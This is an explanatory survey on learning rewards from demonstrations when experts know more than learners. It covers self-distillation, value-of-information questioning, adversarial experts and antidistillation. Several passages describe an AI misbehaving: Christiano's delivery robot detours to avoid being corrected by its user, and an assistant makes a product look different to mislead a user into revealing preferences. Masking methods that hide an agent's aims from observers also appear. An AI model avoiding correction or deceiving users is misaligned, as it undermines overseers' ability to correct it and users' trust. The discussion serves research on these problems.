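Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, dispense with rewards during training. Their method, BIG, infers the reward from recordings, but the recordings contain no evidence about what looking costs, since the expert never looks. The designer has to supply this. BIG works in three steps:

1. It infers a posterior over reward functions from the recordings, taking into account that the expert knew facts the learner doesn't.
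2. The designer adds a prior for the reward in situations where the learner can gather information.
3. In a simulator, the learner finds the policy that does best on average, given what it is still uncertain about.

The first step guards against errors like the robot's belief that a closed café was open. In one test, the expert took a worse route 90% of the time because the better one wasn't available. A learner that ignored availability inferred rewards that led to worse behaviour.

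In the box example, BIG would infer that the woman wants the prize, and the designer would add a penalty of roughly 0.1 for looking. The designer's estimate doesn't have to be accurate, since looking is worthwhile at any penalty below 0.5. In Vuorio and colleagues' example, the rewards are 10 for gold, −100 for a tiger and −1 for listening at the doors. Guessing earns −45 on average, and listening once before choosing earns 9 if listening always reveals the tiger and later rewards aren't discounted. When listening is unreliable, the prior also determines how often the learner listens. If the designer makes listening as rewarding as gold, the learner never opens a door.

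Vuorio and colleagues tested BIG in small simulated worlds, including a maze that the learner saw as an image. BIG did about as well as a learner with a hand-written reward when it had a suitable prior, but without that prior the learner first chose a door at random. The researchers also gave the method a correct model for working out the hidden facts and listed in advance the situations where exploring was allowed, which someone would have to do for a real kitchen too.

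### Language models whose teachers see the solution

Developers of language models face the same difficulty in self-distillation, where one model is both teacher and student. Both get a problem, but only the teacher gets extra information, such as a correct solution. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the best student matches the teacher's average over everything the student can't see, as Weihs and colleagues' copier does.

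*PAST*, a 2026 paper on self-distillation, shows that a student may learn nothing from a teacher that can do the task perfectly. The task is to write a row of digits that is either all zeros or all ones. The student writes zeros and ones at random, so with ten digits it succeeds 0.2% of the time. The teacher knows the last digit of the student's attempt and recommends it at every position. If the teacher wrote the whole row this way, it would always succeed. But the student can't foresee its own last digit, so on average the advice is half zero and half one at every position, and the student learns nothing. Recordings of the teacher would work better here than corrections of the student's own attempts, contrary to the usual argument for DAgger. The teacher's rows are all zeros or all ones, so a student that copied them would learn to repeat its first digit.

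A teacher that sees the solution also reasons differently. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, gave a model 100 difficult maths problems. Without help, it wrote about 13,000 tokens per answer and used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" 183 times. With the full solution in its prompt, it wrote about 1,900 tokens and used such words nine times.

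They then trained the model on 800 correct answers, either all written unaided or all written with the solution in view. Its accuracy on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 54.8% to 51.0% with the unaided answers and to 20.2% with the others. Like the woman who opens the right box at once, the informed teacher leaves out steps that someone without its knowledge needs. These steps give the model a chance to notice that its first idea was wrong, even though they don't reveal new facts about the world.

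The informed answers were also much shorter, so the missing doubt may not explain the whole drop. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) supports the idea that missing doubt matters with a test that involved no solutions. Models did worse after training on their own correct answers, written under an instruction not to express doubt, and one model's score fell from 16.7% to 3.3%. But answers do not always need the extra length that checks add. Kim, Luo and colleagues note that self-distillation shortens answers and improves accuracy in chemistry, where the test questions come from the same six types as the training questions.

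Students can learn better when their teacher is told less. In *DOPD* (2026), students did worse when the teacher saw the final answer than when it had no extra information. They did best when the teacher saw an outline of the steps without the details. A review, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), likewise concludes that giving the teacher information is riskier the more that information presupposes the solution.

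Some developers hide their models' reasoning and show only the actions. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) turned successful action sequences from such models into hints for a teacher. They then trained teacher and student together, rewarding the teacher for success and penalising it for departing from what the student would do. The resulting students were better at planning trips and serving simulated shop customers than models that had learned from full reasoning and then from rewards. Extra information therefore need not be harmful, at least if training limits how the teacher uses it. The method requires rewards and an environment to practise in.

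### Experts who gather information for the learner's sake

The November 2026 report *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, by the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, tests something close to the box example on a real robot. A block lay outside the robot's view, and the robot had to pick it up with the nearer hand. People demonstrated the task by remote control in three ways, and a separate policy learned from each set of recordings:

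| What the person did | Learner chose the right hand | Learner moved the block successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the block directly and reached for it | 50% | 33% |
| Saw only the robot's view, but knew where the block was | 53% | 40% |
| Made the robot lean over and look, then chose a hand | 100% | 60% |

Giving the person the same view as the robot was not enough, because they could still act on what they already knew. Each row has only 30 trials, so the difference in overall success is less certain than the difference in the choice of hand, which is too large to be chance.

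The expert has to gather information in a way that the learner can use. Vuorio and colleagues mention fruit pickers, who feel whether a fruit is ripe. A robot without a sense of touch gains nothing from squeezing the fruit, and should turn it to look at all sides. Someone teaching this robot has to do the same.

Machine experts can learn to do this too. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) includes a simulated task called TunnelVision, in which the expert sees all eight neighbouring squares and the learner sees only the three in front of it. The expert could reach the goal fastest without ever turning, but it has to turn for the learner to see obstacles. Another option is to withhold information from the expert. *Racing the Clock* (2026) compares an expert that knows where an object is with one that has to search room by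 room. The second expert searches for its own benefit, so a learner that interprets its actions literally when inferring rewards won't misread them.

The remedies differ in what they require:

| Remedy | Rewards in training | Simulator or other practice | What the expert must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADVISOR (Weihs and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Answer queries as usual |
| Joint training (Li and colleagues, Penaloza and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Train along with the learner |
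| BIG (Vuorio and colleagues) | No | Yes | Nothing beyond ordinary recordings |
| Causal criterion (Zhang and colleagues) | No | No | Nothing beyond ordinary recordings |
| Looking first (Maniformer team) | No | No | Gather information the learner needs |

BIG also needs a prior for the cost of looking. The causal criterion needs a diagram and helps only if the learner can observe enough.

An expert who looks at something for the learner's benefit also depends on whoever prepares the recordings to keep that movement. Maniformer found that robots reproduced about 90% of the extra distance in demonstrations with needless detours, and it advises developers to remove such movements. A program that checks only for short, direct paths would also treat leaning over to look as a detour, so the paper recommends keeping movements that gather information.

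## When will a learner ask about the reward instead of acting on its best guess?

In *IRL and VOI*, an essay on Arbital, Christiano shows that some learners that are unsure what a person wants will not try to find out, and may even avoid being told. "VOI" stands for the value of information, which is how much better an agent can expect to do if it learns something before acting.

His example is a robot that has to deliver an item from a shop. Based on what it has seen so far, the robot assigns a 60% probability to the user wanting the item at home and 40% to the office. Delivery to the right place is worth 1 and to the wrong place 0. One route to the house passes a restaurant where the user is having lunch. If the user sees the robot going to the wrong place, they will say so, and the robot will change course.

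### Why the robot may avoid its user

Suppose the robot picks the most probable reward function and maximises it. At the moment that is "home", so the robot scores a delivery to the house as 1 and a delivery to the office as 0. If it stays away from the restaurant, it will deliver to the house and score 1. If it passes the restaurant, there is a 40% chance that the user will redirect it to the office, so it expects a score of

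0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 0 = 0.6.

Avoiding the user raises the expected score by 0.4, so the robot will take any detour that costs less than this.

A robot that treats the user's wish as an unknown fact scores the same routes differently. Avoiding the user is worth 0.6, because the robot delivers to the house and is right 60% of the time. Meeting the user is worth 1, because the robot then always delivers to the right place. This robot will therefore give up as much as 0.4 in reward to get the same correction. The other robot's figure is also 0.4, since both equal the probability of a correction, but that robot counts a correction as losing a point and this one counts it as gaining a point.

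The robot that avoids its user has no false beliefs about them. It uses all its beliefs to predict what the user will say, but only its best guess about the reward to score the result. Averaging the two reward functions only partly solves the problem. The robot then values the house at 0.6 and the office at 0.4, whatever the user says later. Avoiding the user scores 0.6, while meeting them scores 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.52, so the robot will still give up as much as 0.08 in reward to stay away. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a robot should plan with its average estimate, but this result applies only when the robot will get no more evidence about the reward.

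Christiano also considers robots that ignore part of the problem. A robot that ignores what the user says would continue to the house despite any protests, and would still take the detour if the user might switch it off. A robot that ignores the possibility that its goal may change has no reason to avoid the user or seek them out.

### Two remedies

The robot could learn how the user wants it to proceed, as well as where they want the item. The user would say no if asked whether the robot should dodge them to escape correction, and the robot can learn this the same way it learns the address. Christiano points out that such preferences are more like robust instructions than human values, since the user doesn't fundamentally care about the robot's methods. An agent that does what its overseer would approve of, or that copies its user, already follows this approach.

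Christiano considers this remedy more ad hoc than the alternative. For example, a robot told "don't avoid me" must still decide whether to walk an extra mile to the restaurant to ask. It has to predict what the user would think of that, and the user may never have thought about it. But the method is easy to adapt to machines with limited memory that can only reason approximately.

The alternative is to fix one definition of the goal at the start and let only the robot's beliefs change. The robot then maximises

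Σ P(θ | everything it will have observed) · U(outcome; θ),

where θ stands for what the user wants and U for how good the outcome is for someone who wants that. Future observations have to count. If the user says "office" at the restaurant, the definition gives "office" a probability of 1, so delivering there scores 1. If the definition included only past observations, the probabilities would stay at 60% and 40%, and the robot would again pay up to 0.08 to avoid the user.

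Christiano finds this solution more attractive, and relatively easy to implement in simple domains. But in general, a robot can't compute the probability of everything a person might want. It also needs a common scale for possible preferences. Suppose the designer makes a correct delivery worth 2 instead of 1 if the user wants the office. Without feedback, the robot's expected reward is now 0.8 for the office and 0.6 for the house, so it goes to the office, although it has no new evidence about the user. Recordings of a perfect expert can't show which scale is right, because doubling all her rewards would not change what she does.

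Christiano thinks both remedies can work and that a learner needs at least one of them. He does not see the problem as a serious obstacle to learning what people value.

### Which questions are worth asking?

The value of a question *q* is the expected reward with the answer minus the expected reward without it:

VoI(*q*) = Σ P(answer) · max E[*R*(*a*) | answer] − max E[*R*(*a*)].

The sum runs over the possible answers, and each maximum is over the actions *a* available to the learner. The delivery robot gets 1 with the answer and 0.6 without it, so the question is worth 0.4. The robot should ask when asking reduces its reward by less than 0.4.

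Many methods instead choose questions by information gain, which is how much the answer is expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty. A learner using such a method can end up asking questions whose answers won't change what it does. Suppose the robot thinks the user is equally likely to prefer blue or green wrapping paper, but the shop has only blue. Asking about the paper would give it 1 bit of information, and asking about the address 0.97 bits, so a robot that maximises information gain asks about the paper.

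*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* applies the value of information to language models with a method called REVOIR. A language model lists several things the user might mean and judges how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how well it could respond after each. It asks only if the expected improvement is worth the user's time. On ambiguous factual questions, methods based on uncertainty gave answers of similar quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In simulated cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences. A model trained to ask satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

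If the user can correct the delivery robot afterwards, it can act instead of asking. Suppose a question lowers the reward by *c*, a correction lowers it by *k*, and a correction always leads to the right delivery. The robot gets 1 − *c* if it asks first and 1 − 0.4*k* on average if it just sets off. If *c* and *k* are equal, it should set off and wait for any correction. It should ask first if *k* is more than 2.5 times *c*, for instance because the user would have to send the item back. In the tests with a small Llama model, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct it.

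*CONTRA* (2026) makes a similar calculation for programming. It writes programs based on different possible answers to a question and checks whether the programs behave differently, because the question is worth asking only if they do.

### Learning from reactions

A learner can also act in a way that makes people reveal what they want. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, give the example of a driver who wants to change lanes and edges over slightly to see whether the car in the next lane will make room. They programmed a self-driving car to plan such tests. Its reward at each step is

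H(*b*_before) − H(*b*_after) + λ · *r*_goal.

Here *b* is the car's belief about the other driver, H measures how uncertain that belief is, and *r*_goal is the car's ordinary reward, which includes avoiding collisions. The car predicts how an attentive driver and a distracted driver would react to each manoeuvre, and looks for one where their reactions would differ. It learned to edge into the other lane, brake lightly in front of the other car and creep into a junction.

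Eight people drove in a simulator to test this, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The car estimated their attention more accurately when it tested them than when it only observed them. It also backed off when it detected that a driver was distracted.

Sadigh and colleagues suggest using the same approach to learn people's goals. A robot could commit to one goal to see whether the user objects, as when the delivery robot sets off for the house in full view of the restaurant. They warn that people may dislike such tests and may change in response to them. For example, a cautious driver may become aggressive when another car keeps cutting in. The method assumes the driver's state stays the same and needs a good model of how each type of driver reacts.

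In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) let the learner change the expert's surroundings. In one test, an expert steers a cart through a maze to collect three prizes, and only she knows where they are. The learner controls the doors and announces before each round which ones it will open at each location. This lets it choose the maze, and her route through it is a new demonstration.

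If the learner can create any environment and the expert responds perfectly, every reward function has an environment in which the expert's behaviour identifies it, apart from its scale and an added constant. The learner can't pick this environment in advance, because it depends on the reward the learner is trying to find, but the learner can test any particular guess in a single round.

Each round, their algorithm picks at random a reward function that fits everything the expert has done so far and acts as if it were true. It doesn't calculate the value of information. The expert's response may then rule out some of the remaining reward functions. After a few rounds, this learner lost much less reward than one that had watched her in only one maze. When the expert made mistakes, more recordings in the same maze helped, but new mazes helped more.

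### Learning preferences by misleading people

A learner can also find out what people want by changing what they see. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistants that share the human's goals but may not know what those goals are. It defines interference as choosing an action that leaves the human less informed than another action with the same effects would.

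In one example, a user chooses between two computers. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about who made the processor. Both are CPU computers, so her choice reveals only which manufacturer she prefers. If the assistant makes one of them look like a GPU computer, her choice reveals which type she wants. The assistant can use this when it must later choose between the two types for her.

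Suppose the right type is worth 10 and the right manufacturer is worth 1, and the assistant has no idea which type she prefers. If it shows her the truth, she gets the right manufacturer now and the right type half the time later, for an average total of 6. If it misleads her, she gets the right manufacturer only half the time but always gets the right type later, for an average total of 10.5.

The assistant could simply ask the user what she prefers. Emmons and colleagues prove that it never needs to interfere if both sides can send each other messages freely. It also doesn't need to interfere if the user signals her preference by a code, such as choosing the first computer if she likes GPUs, but she is unlikely to do this. Emmons and colleagues argue that interference still matters in practice because messages take time, people can misunderstand them, and asking before every decision would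 be cumbersome.

This example is a problem for the fixed-goal remedy, because a fixed goal gives the assistant a reason to gather evidence about the user's wishes but no reason to do so honestly, unless the goal includes honesty. An assistant that learns how its user wants it to proceed could predict that she doesn't want it to mislead her.

Emmons and colleagues also describe interference that has nothing to do with learning preferences. An assistant that can't send messages might hide software that won't run on the user's system. It might also simplify a decision for someone who makes mistakes. Suppose one of two settings is better by either 1 or 7 points, with equal probability, and the user is a Boltzmann expert with a temperature of 1. She gets 3.86 points on average if she reads a manual that gives the exact difference, and 3.93 if she reads a summary that says only which setting is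 better, which leads her to treat the difference as 4.

### Delegating to an advisor

A learner can let someone else decide instead of asking a question. Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies an agent that can hand any decision to an advisor. The advisor knows the environment and the reward, while the agent knows neither and learns from what the advisor does. Delegating also helps the agent avoid traps, which are mistakes it could never undo.

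The agent delegates if it expects to lose too much by acting alone, compared with an agent that knew the truth. A reader's comment on the essay explains where to set the limit. Let *t* be how many steps ahead the agent plans and β how reliable the advisor is. If the agent accepts an expected loss of up to 1/(β*t*^(1/*x*)) per step, then:

- acting alone loses up to about *t*^(1 − 1/*x*)/β in total;
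- the agent delegates at most about *t*^(2/*x*) times and loses about 1/β each time through the advisor's mistakes, a total of *t*^(2/*x*)/β.

The two losses grow at the same rate if 1 − 1/*x* = 2/*x*, which gives *x* = 3. With this value, and ignoring constant factors, an agent that plans a million steps ahead delegates at most 10,000 times, or 1% of the time.

Kosoy proves that such an agent can get close to the best possible reward as it plans further and further ahead. This requires that:

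- the agent's prior includes the truth;
- the advisor usually chooses well, and its reliability β grows faster than *t*^(2/3);
- the agent can avoid manipulating or "corrupting" the advisor for a long time at little cost, and the advisor tries extremely hard to prevent this.

Kosoy calls the assumptions about the advisor unrealistically strong, but one of them can be relaxed. If the advisor has only beliefs about the environment, and the agent is right to trust them, the agent does about as well as anyone could with those beliefs. The guarantee also doesn't let us conclude anything definite about an agent with a short horizon, such as a robot with one parcel to deliver.

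### When do language models ask?

Language models often don't ask for clarification even when they can tell that a question is unclear. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, although they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When simply given the questions, they nearly always answered, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time.

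Some newer models ask more. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave models office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in real use, the programming agent Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, but warns that some of Claude's questions may be unnecessary or come at the wrong time.

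Making models ask more questions isn't enough. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) tested whether agents would ask about rules they would need in later sessions. Most agents rarely asked, and when required to ask one question per session, they still discovered less than 16% of the rules. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had simulated users describe computer tasks in their own words, often leaving things out. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met 44% of the requirements on average, compared with 69% when given the original instructions. Only 24% of their questions were about something the user had left out, and requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question did not make up the difference. Better questions would solve only part of the problem, because the models often made mistakes about things the user had told them.

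Models do better when they are explicitly told to ask for clarification. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran a test based on 100 freelance software projects, in which models were told to question a simulated client before writing any code. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on questions about what the client wanted, and its software passed every test in 67 projects. Models that understood the client better also tended to write better software, but stronger models may simply be better at both.

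A model trained to copy good questions doesn't learn when asking is worth the lost points. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) use a game in which a customer asks about "that jacket" and the assistant has to work out which one. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and each question loses 0.1. If one question would identify the jacket, asking earns 0.9. Guessing earns 2*p* − 1 on average, where *p* is the probability of being right, so the assistant should ask unless it is more than 95% sure. If each question lost 0.5, it should ask only when it was less than 75% sure. A model that copies an ideal questioner will behave the same in both cases, because its training penalizes an unnecessary question and a wrong answer equally. Khebour and Krishnaswamy instead had a fixed model write both a question and an answer, and used rewards to train a separate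 component to choose between them. That component chose the right number of questions more consistently than two standard reinforcement learning methods.

Questions also can't reveal preferences people don't have yet. *Beyond expert users* (2026) simulates shoppers who work out what they want during the conversation. The models found suitable products when they had the full list of preferences, but none did as well when they had to ask. Giving the shoppers detailed descriptions of the products under discussion helped substantially. Like the woman who has tried neither coffee nor tea, these shoppers first need the assistant's help to find out what they like.

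### How should an expert teach a learner that can ask?

An expert who expects questions has less reason to teach through her demonstration. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paperclip game, the expert teaches by making one paperclip and one staple when θ, the value of a paperclip, is between about 0.446 and 0.554. Suppose the robot still expects a literal expert but can ask her for the exact value of θ after the demonstration.

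If asking a question reduces the reward by 0.01, she should teach by making one of each only when θ is between 0.495 and 0.505. When θ is below 0.5, making one of each instead of two staples reduces the reward by 1 − 2θ. If this is more than 0.01, it is better to make two staples and let the robot ask. A small penalty for asking therefore makes her behave more like a literal expert.

If asking a question lowers the reward by 1, the robot won't ask. After seeing two staples, it thinks θ could be anything from 0 to 0.5, and learning the exact value would add only 0.28 to the reward on average. But if θ is 0.49, the expert knows that the answer would add 4.1. She can't rely on the robot to ask, so she should teach as before. To decide what to demonstrate, she has to predict which questions the robot will consider worthwhile, given that it knows less than she does.

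The robot also won't ask about possibilities that haven't occurred to it. If it knows that some people take sugar in their coffee, the woman can rely on it to ask about sugar. But she should show it the spare coffee in the cupboard if it has never considered that the coffee tin might run out. Language models can have the same problem. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) found that GPT 5.4 Pro and GPT 5.3 Codex hardly used the option to ask a human because they rarely noticed that information was missing. Someone who gives such a model a task should include the details it is likely to overlook, even if it can ask.

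## What if the expert does not want to be understood or copied?

Experts who teach, simplify the task or answer questions want the learner to do well. A café owner doesn't want this if the learner is a competitor's robot. She can hide what she is aiming for, so that the robot infers the wrong reward, or she can make her behaviour a bad example to copy. Researchers have studied the first strategy in computer attacks and military radar, and the second in language models, whose owners don't want competitors to train on the models' answers.

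### A thief and a guard

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the assistance game zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. As before, only one player knows the reward parameter θ. The main application is computer security. An attacker may want payment details or control of a factory's machines, and the defender has to work out which while protecting the network.

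In a simpler example, a thief and a guard each choose between a museum and a gallery on each of two nights. A theft from the museum is worth θ to the thief, and one from the gallery is worth 1 − θ. If the guard is in the same building, the theft succeeds only half the time. The thief's θ is 2/3, so he prefers the museum, but the guard has records from a time when θ was 1/3. If she relies on them, she waits at the gallery on both nights and the thief earns 4/3 at the museum. A guard without records tosses a coin on the first night, sees the thief at the museum and waits for him there on the second. The thief then earns an average of 1/2 on the first night and 1/3 on the second, a total of 5/6. Old records can be worse than none if the expert's goals have changed.

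This calculation assumes that the thief goes straight to the museum. If the guard always returns to the building where she last saw him, he can do better by starting with the gallery. He earns only 1/4 on the first night, but on the second she waits at the gallery and leaves the museum unguarded.

A guard who foresees this trick should not fully trust what she sees on the first night. Suppose she initially considers θ = 1/3 and θ = 2/3 equally likely. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the thief picks a building at random on the first night, regardless of which he prefers. On the second night, the guard has a 7/8 chance of returning to the building where she saw him. This probability makes either building an equally good first choice for him.

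| Thief's first visit | Guard's second night | First night | Second night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The building he prefers | Always where she saw him | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| The other building | Always where she saw him | 1/4 | 2/3 | 11/12 |
| Either, at random | Where she saw him, with probability 7/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 7/8 |

Compared with a thief who goes straight to the building he prefers, the equilibrium thief gives up 1/8 on the first night to hide his preference and gains 1/6 on the second. On the last night he has no reason to hide it, so he goes to the building he prefers.

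Zhang and colleagues simulated attacks on computer networks with up to 64 states and 676 possible actions for each side. Attackers earned less against defenders that learned during the attack than against defenders that relied on an objective inferred from earlier behaviour. The researchers suspect that the learning defenders did well because an attacker can deceive only for so long before it has to pursue its real goal.

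A defender who knew the attacker's strategy could infer θ from the attacker's actions by Bayes' rule, but the attacker has no reason to disclose the strategy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagined a coordinator that gives both players their policies, but such a coordinator makes no sense when the players are opponents.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem with a second game, the dual game. In it, the attacker chooses θ and receives a bonus that depends on the choice. The defender keeps track of the bonus for each possible θ and can update these bonuses after seeing the attacker's action and the new state. Solving the dual game gives the defender a strategy that does as well as possible in the worst case. The defender can therefore protect the network without calculating how likely each objective is.

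### Hiding a preference in a shopping basket

An expert can also hide a reward by acting slightly worse than she could, so that her true preferences barely fit her behaviour. This is called inverse-inverse reinforcement learning, because the expert works against a learner using inverse reinforcement learning. It relies on a test economists use to check whether a shopper's purchases are consistent with any stable preferences.

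Suppose the woman spends 6 euros a week on coffee and cake. Her utility, the number she tries to maximise, is the square root of the number of coffees plus the square root of the number of cakes. In the first week, a coffee costs 1 euro and a cake costs 2, so she does best by buying four coffees and one cake. In the second week, the prices are reversed, so she buys one coffee and four cakes. Her utility is 3 in both weeks. The café sees the prices and her purchases but not her utility.

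Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, explains the test, which comes from a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat. Write α_k for the prices in week *k* and β_k for what she bought. Her purchases are consistent with maximising some utility if there are numbers φ_k and positive numbers λ_k such that, for every pair of weeks *s* and *k*,

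φ_s ≤ φ_k + λ_k α_k · (β_s − β_k).

Here φ_k is the utility of that week's purchases, and λ_k is the utility that one more euro would have added. The purchases of week *s* can be better than those of week *k* only if they would have cost more in week *k*, because otherwise she would have bought them then. Many sets of numbers usually satisfy the inequalities, so the café gets a set of possible utility functions.

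The feasibility margin measures by how much her true utility passes this test. It is the slack left in the inequalities when φ and λ take their true values. The second week's purchases would have cost 9 euros at the first week's prices, 3 more than she spent, and one more euro would have added 0.25 to her utility. Both weeks have the same utility, 3, so the utilities cancel and the 3 extra euros give a margin of 0.25 · 3 = 0.75. The same calculation with the weeks swapped also gives 0.75.

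An observer who wants a single estimate may choose one from the middle of the set, or the one with the largest margin. Someone who wants to hide her utility should therefore move it towards the edge. In Krishnamurthy's method, she picks a masking coefficient η between 0 and 1 and looks for the purchases that lose the least utility while satisfying

new margin ≤ (1 − η) · original margin.

With η = 0 she changes nothing, and with η = 1 her true utility lies on the edge of the set. She might move towards the edge like this, with the amounts reversed in the second week:

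| Purchases in the first week | Utility | Utility lost | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 coffees, 1 cake | 3.00 | 0% | 0.75 |
| 3 coffees, 1.5 cakes | 2.96 | 1.4% | 0.43 |
| 2 coffees, 2 cakes | 2.83 | 5.7% | 0 |

A first small step away from her best choice hardly reduces her utility, but going twice as far loses about four times as much. If she buys two coffees and two cakes every week, she looks like someone who only wants coffee and cake in equal numbers, whatever they cost.

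### A radar that hides its aims

A cognitive radar adjusts its signal to the target it is tracking. A target such as a drone can test the radar with its own manoeuvres. The manoeuvres correspond to the prices, and the precision with which the radar measures each aspect of the drone's movement corresponds to the purchases. A drone that works out the radar's utility can predict what the radar will do next and jam it more effectively.

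*How can a Cognitive Radar Mask its Cognition?* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2021) simulated 50 rounds between a radar and a target. The more thoroughly the radar hid its utility, the more performance it lost. A follow-up, *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2022), confirmed this with more complex signals. In both papers, hiding a quadratic utility took only about a tenth as much change in behaviour as hiding another common utility equally well. How much an expert loses by hiding therefore depends heavily on what it wants.

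The paper that introduced the name, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, hides a different secret. Here the adversary already knows the radar's utility, which is the strength of its signal relative to interference and noise, and can influence it by creating interference. It wants to find out the radar's power budget. If *g*(β) is the power that signal β uses and *u*_k(β) its utility in round *k*, the margin is the smallest value of

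*g*(β_j) − *g*(β_k) − λ_k (*u*_k(β_j) − *u*_k(β_k))

over all pairs of different rounds *j* and *k*. The radar reduces this margin by using slightly more or less power than its budget prescribes, then choosing the best signal for the altered budget. In a simulation with 100 rounds, small deviations hid the budget to a large extent, though the radar had to deviate further to hide it more completely. If the budget is a hard physical limit, the radar obviously can't exceed it.

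The 2022 follow-up also considers an adversary that has noisy measurements and uses a statistical test to check whether the radar is maximising any utility at all. The radar chooses signals that make the adversary more likely to conclude, wrongly, that it is not. If the radar's only objective is to fool the test, it sends the same signal every time, like the woman with her two coffees and two cakes.

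These methods assume that the adversary doesn't know about the masking. A low margin makes the true utility look like a poor guess but leaves it in the set of possible utilities, so an adversary who suspects masking can search near the edge of that set. The radar would then have the same problem as the thief, whose bluff stops working if he always uses the same one. Pattanayak and colleagues leave the case of a suspicious adversary to future work, as does the follow-up.

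### Lying about preferences to a shared learner

People may also misreport their preferences to a learner that is supposed to help them, if it has to help others too. Suppose three flatmates share a robot that makes one pot of coffee each morning. On a scale from 0 to 10, they like their coffee at strengths 4, 6 and 8. The robot asks them and uses the average, which is 6. If the one who prefers 8 says 10, the average rises to 6.7. The one who prefers 4 can respond by saying 0, and the third then has to say 8 to bring the average back to 6. The shared pot is the same as if everyone had told the truth, but the robot has learned three wrong preferences, one off by 4 points and two off by 2. It will therefore make the wrong coffee when only one flatmate is at home.

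The robot could instead use the median, the middle answer, which is also 6 if everyone tells the truth. The flatmate who prefers 8 gains nothing by saying 10, because the middle answer stays at 6, and any answer below 6 would make the coffee weaker. Economists call such a rule strategyproof, meaning nobody can gain by lying.

The median's drawback is that it ignores how far people are from the result. Suppose the flatmates prefer 4, 4 and 10, and each one's dissatisfaction is the square of the difference between the actual strength and the one they prefer. Total dissatisfaction is 36 with the median of 4, but would be 24 with the average of 6 if everyone told the truth.

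Developers of language models face the same problem when they train one model on many people's ratings. A rater who wants the model to lean further in one direction has a reason to exaggerate. Answers also differ in many ways at once, so there may be no middle answer. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed that if people may rank the options in any order, a non-random rule that can select three or more options and never rewards lying must let one person decide everything. The coffee robot avoids this result only because each flatmate has one favourite strength and likes the coffee less the further it is from that strength.

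These flatmates would tell the truth to a robot of their own, but the thief would not, because his conflict is with the learner itself.

### Why owners of language models want to prevent copying

A language model that solves a difficult problem usually writes out its reasoning before the answer. Anyone who collects enough of these reasoning traces can use them as demonstrations to train a smaller model. A competitor may then get the abilities of the original model, called the teacher, for a fraction of what the teacher's owner paid to develop them. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, add that the copies often don't inherit what the teacher learned in safety training, such as resistance to harmful requests.

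*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) describes how copying AI models became a public dispute. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek was accused of training on outputs of American models. A rebuttal followed, but the allegations returned in 2026. That year, Anthropic and Google published reports about attempts to copy their models, and in September three US agencies issued a joint advisory accusing AI companies based in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to the paper, Anthropic reported that attackers spread their requests over many accounts in different places.

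Companies commonly respond to copying by hiding a model's reasoning or replacing it with a summary. This also makes it harder for customers to check how the model reached its answer or to learn from its reasoning. Antidistillation methods try to leave the reasoning visible while making it less useful for training other models.

### Antidistillation sampling

Savani and colleagues change how the teacher's tokens are sampled, favoring tokens that suit its answer but would make a student trained on them worse. The teacher's owner doesn't know which student a competitor will use, so the owner uses one of its own small models, called the proxy, as a stand-in for the student.

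Let ℓ(θ) be the proxy's loss on the task that the owner wants to protect, such as solving maths problems, where θ now stands for the proxy's weights. One small training step on a token *x* changes this loss by about

η · ∇ℓ(θ) · ∇log *p*(*x*; θ),

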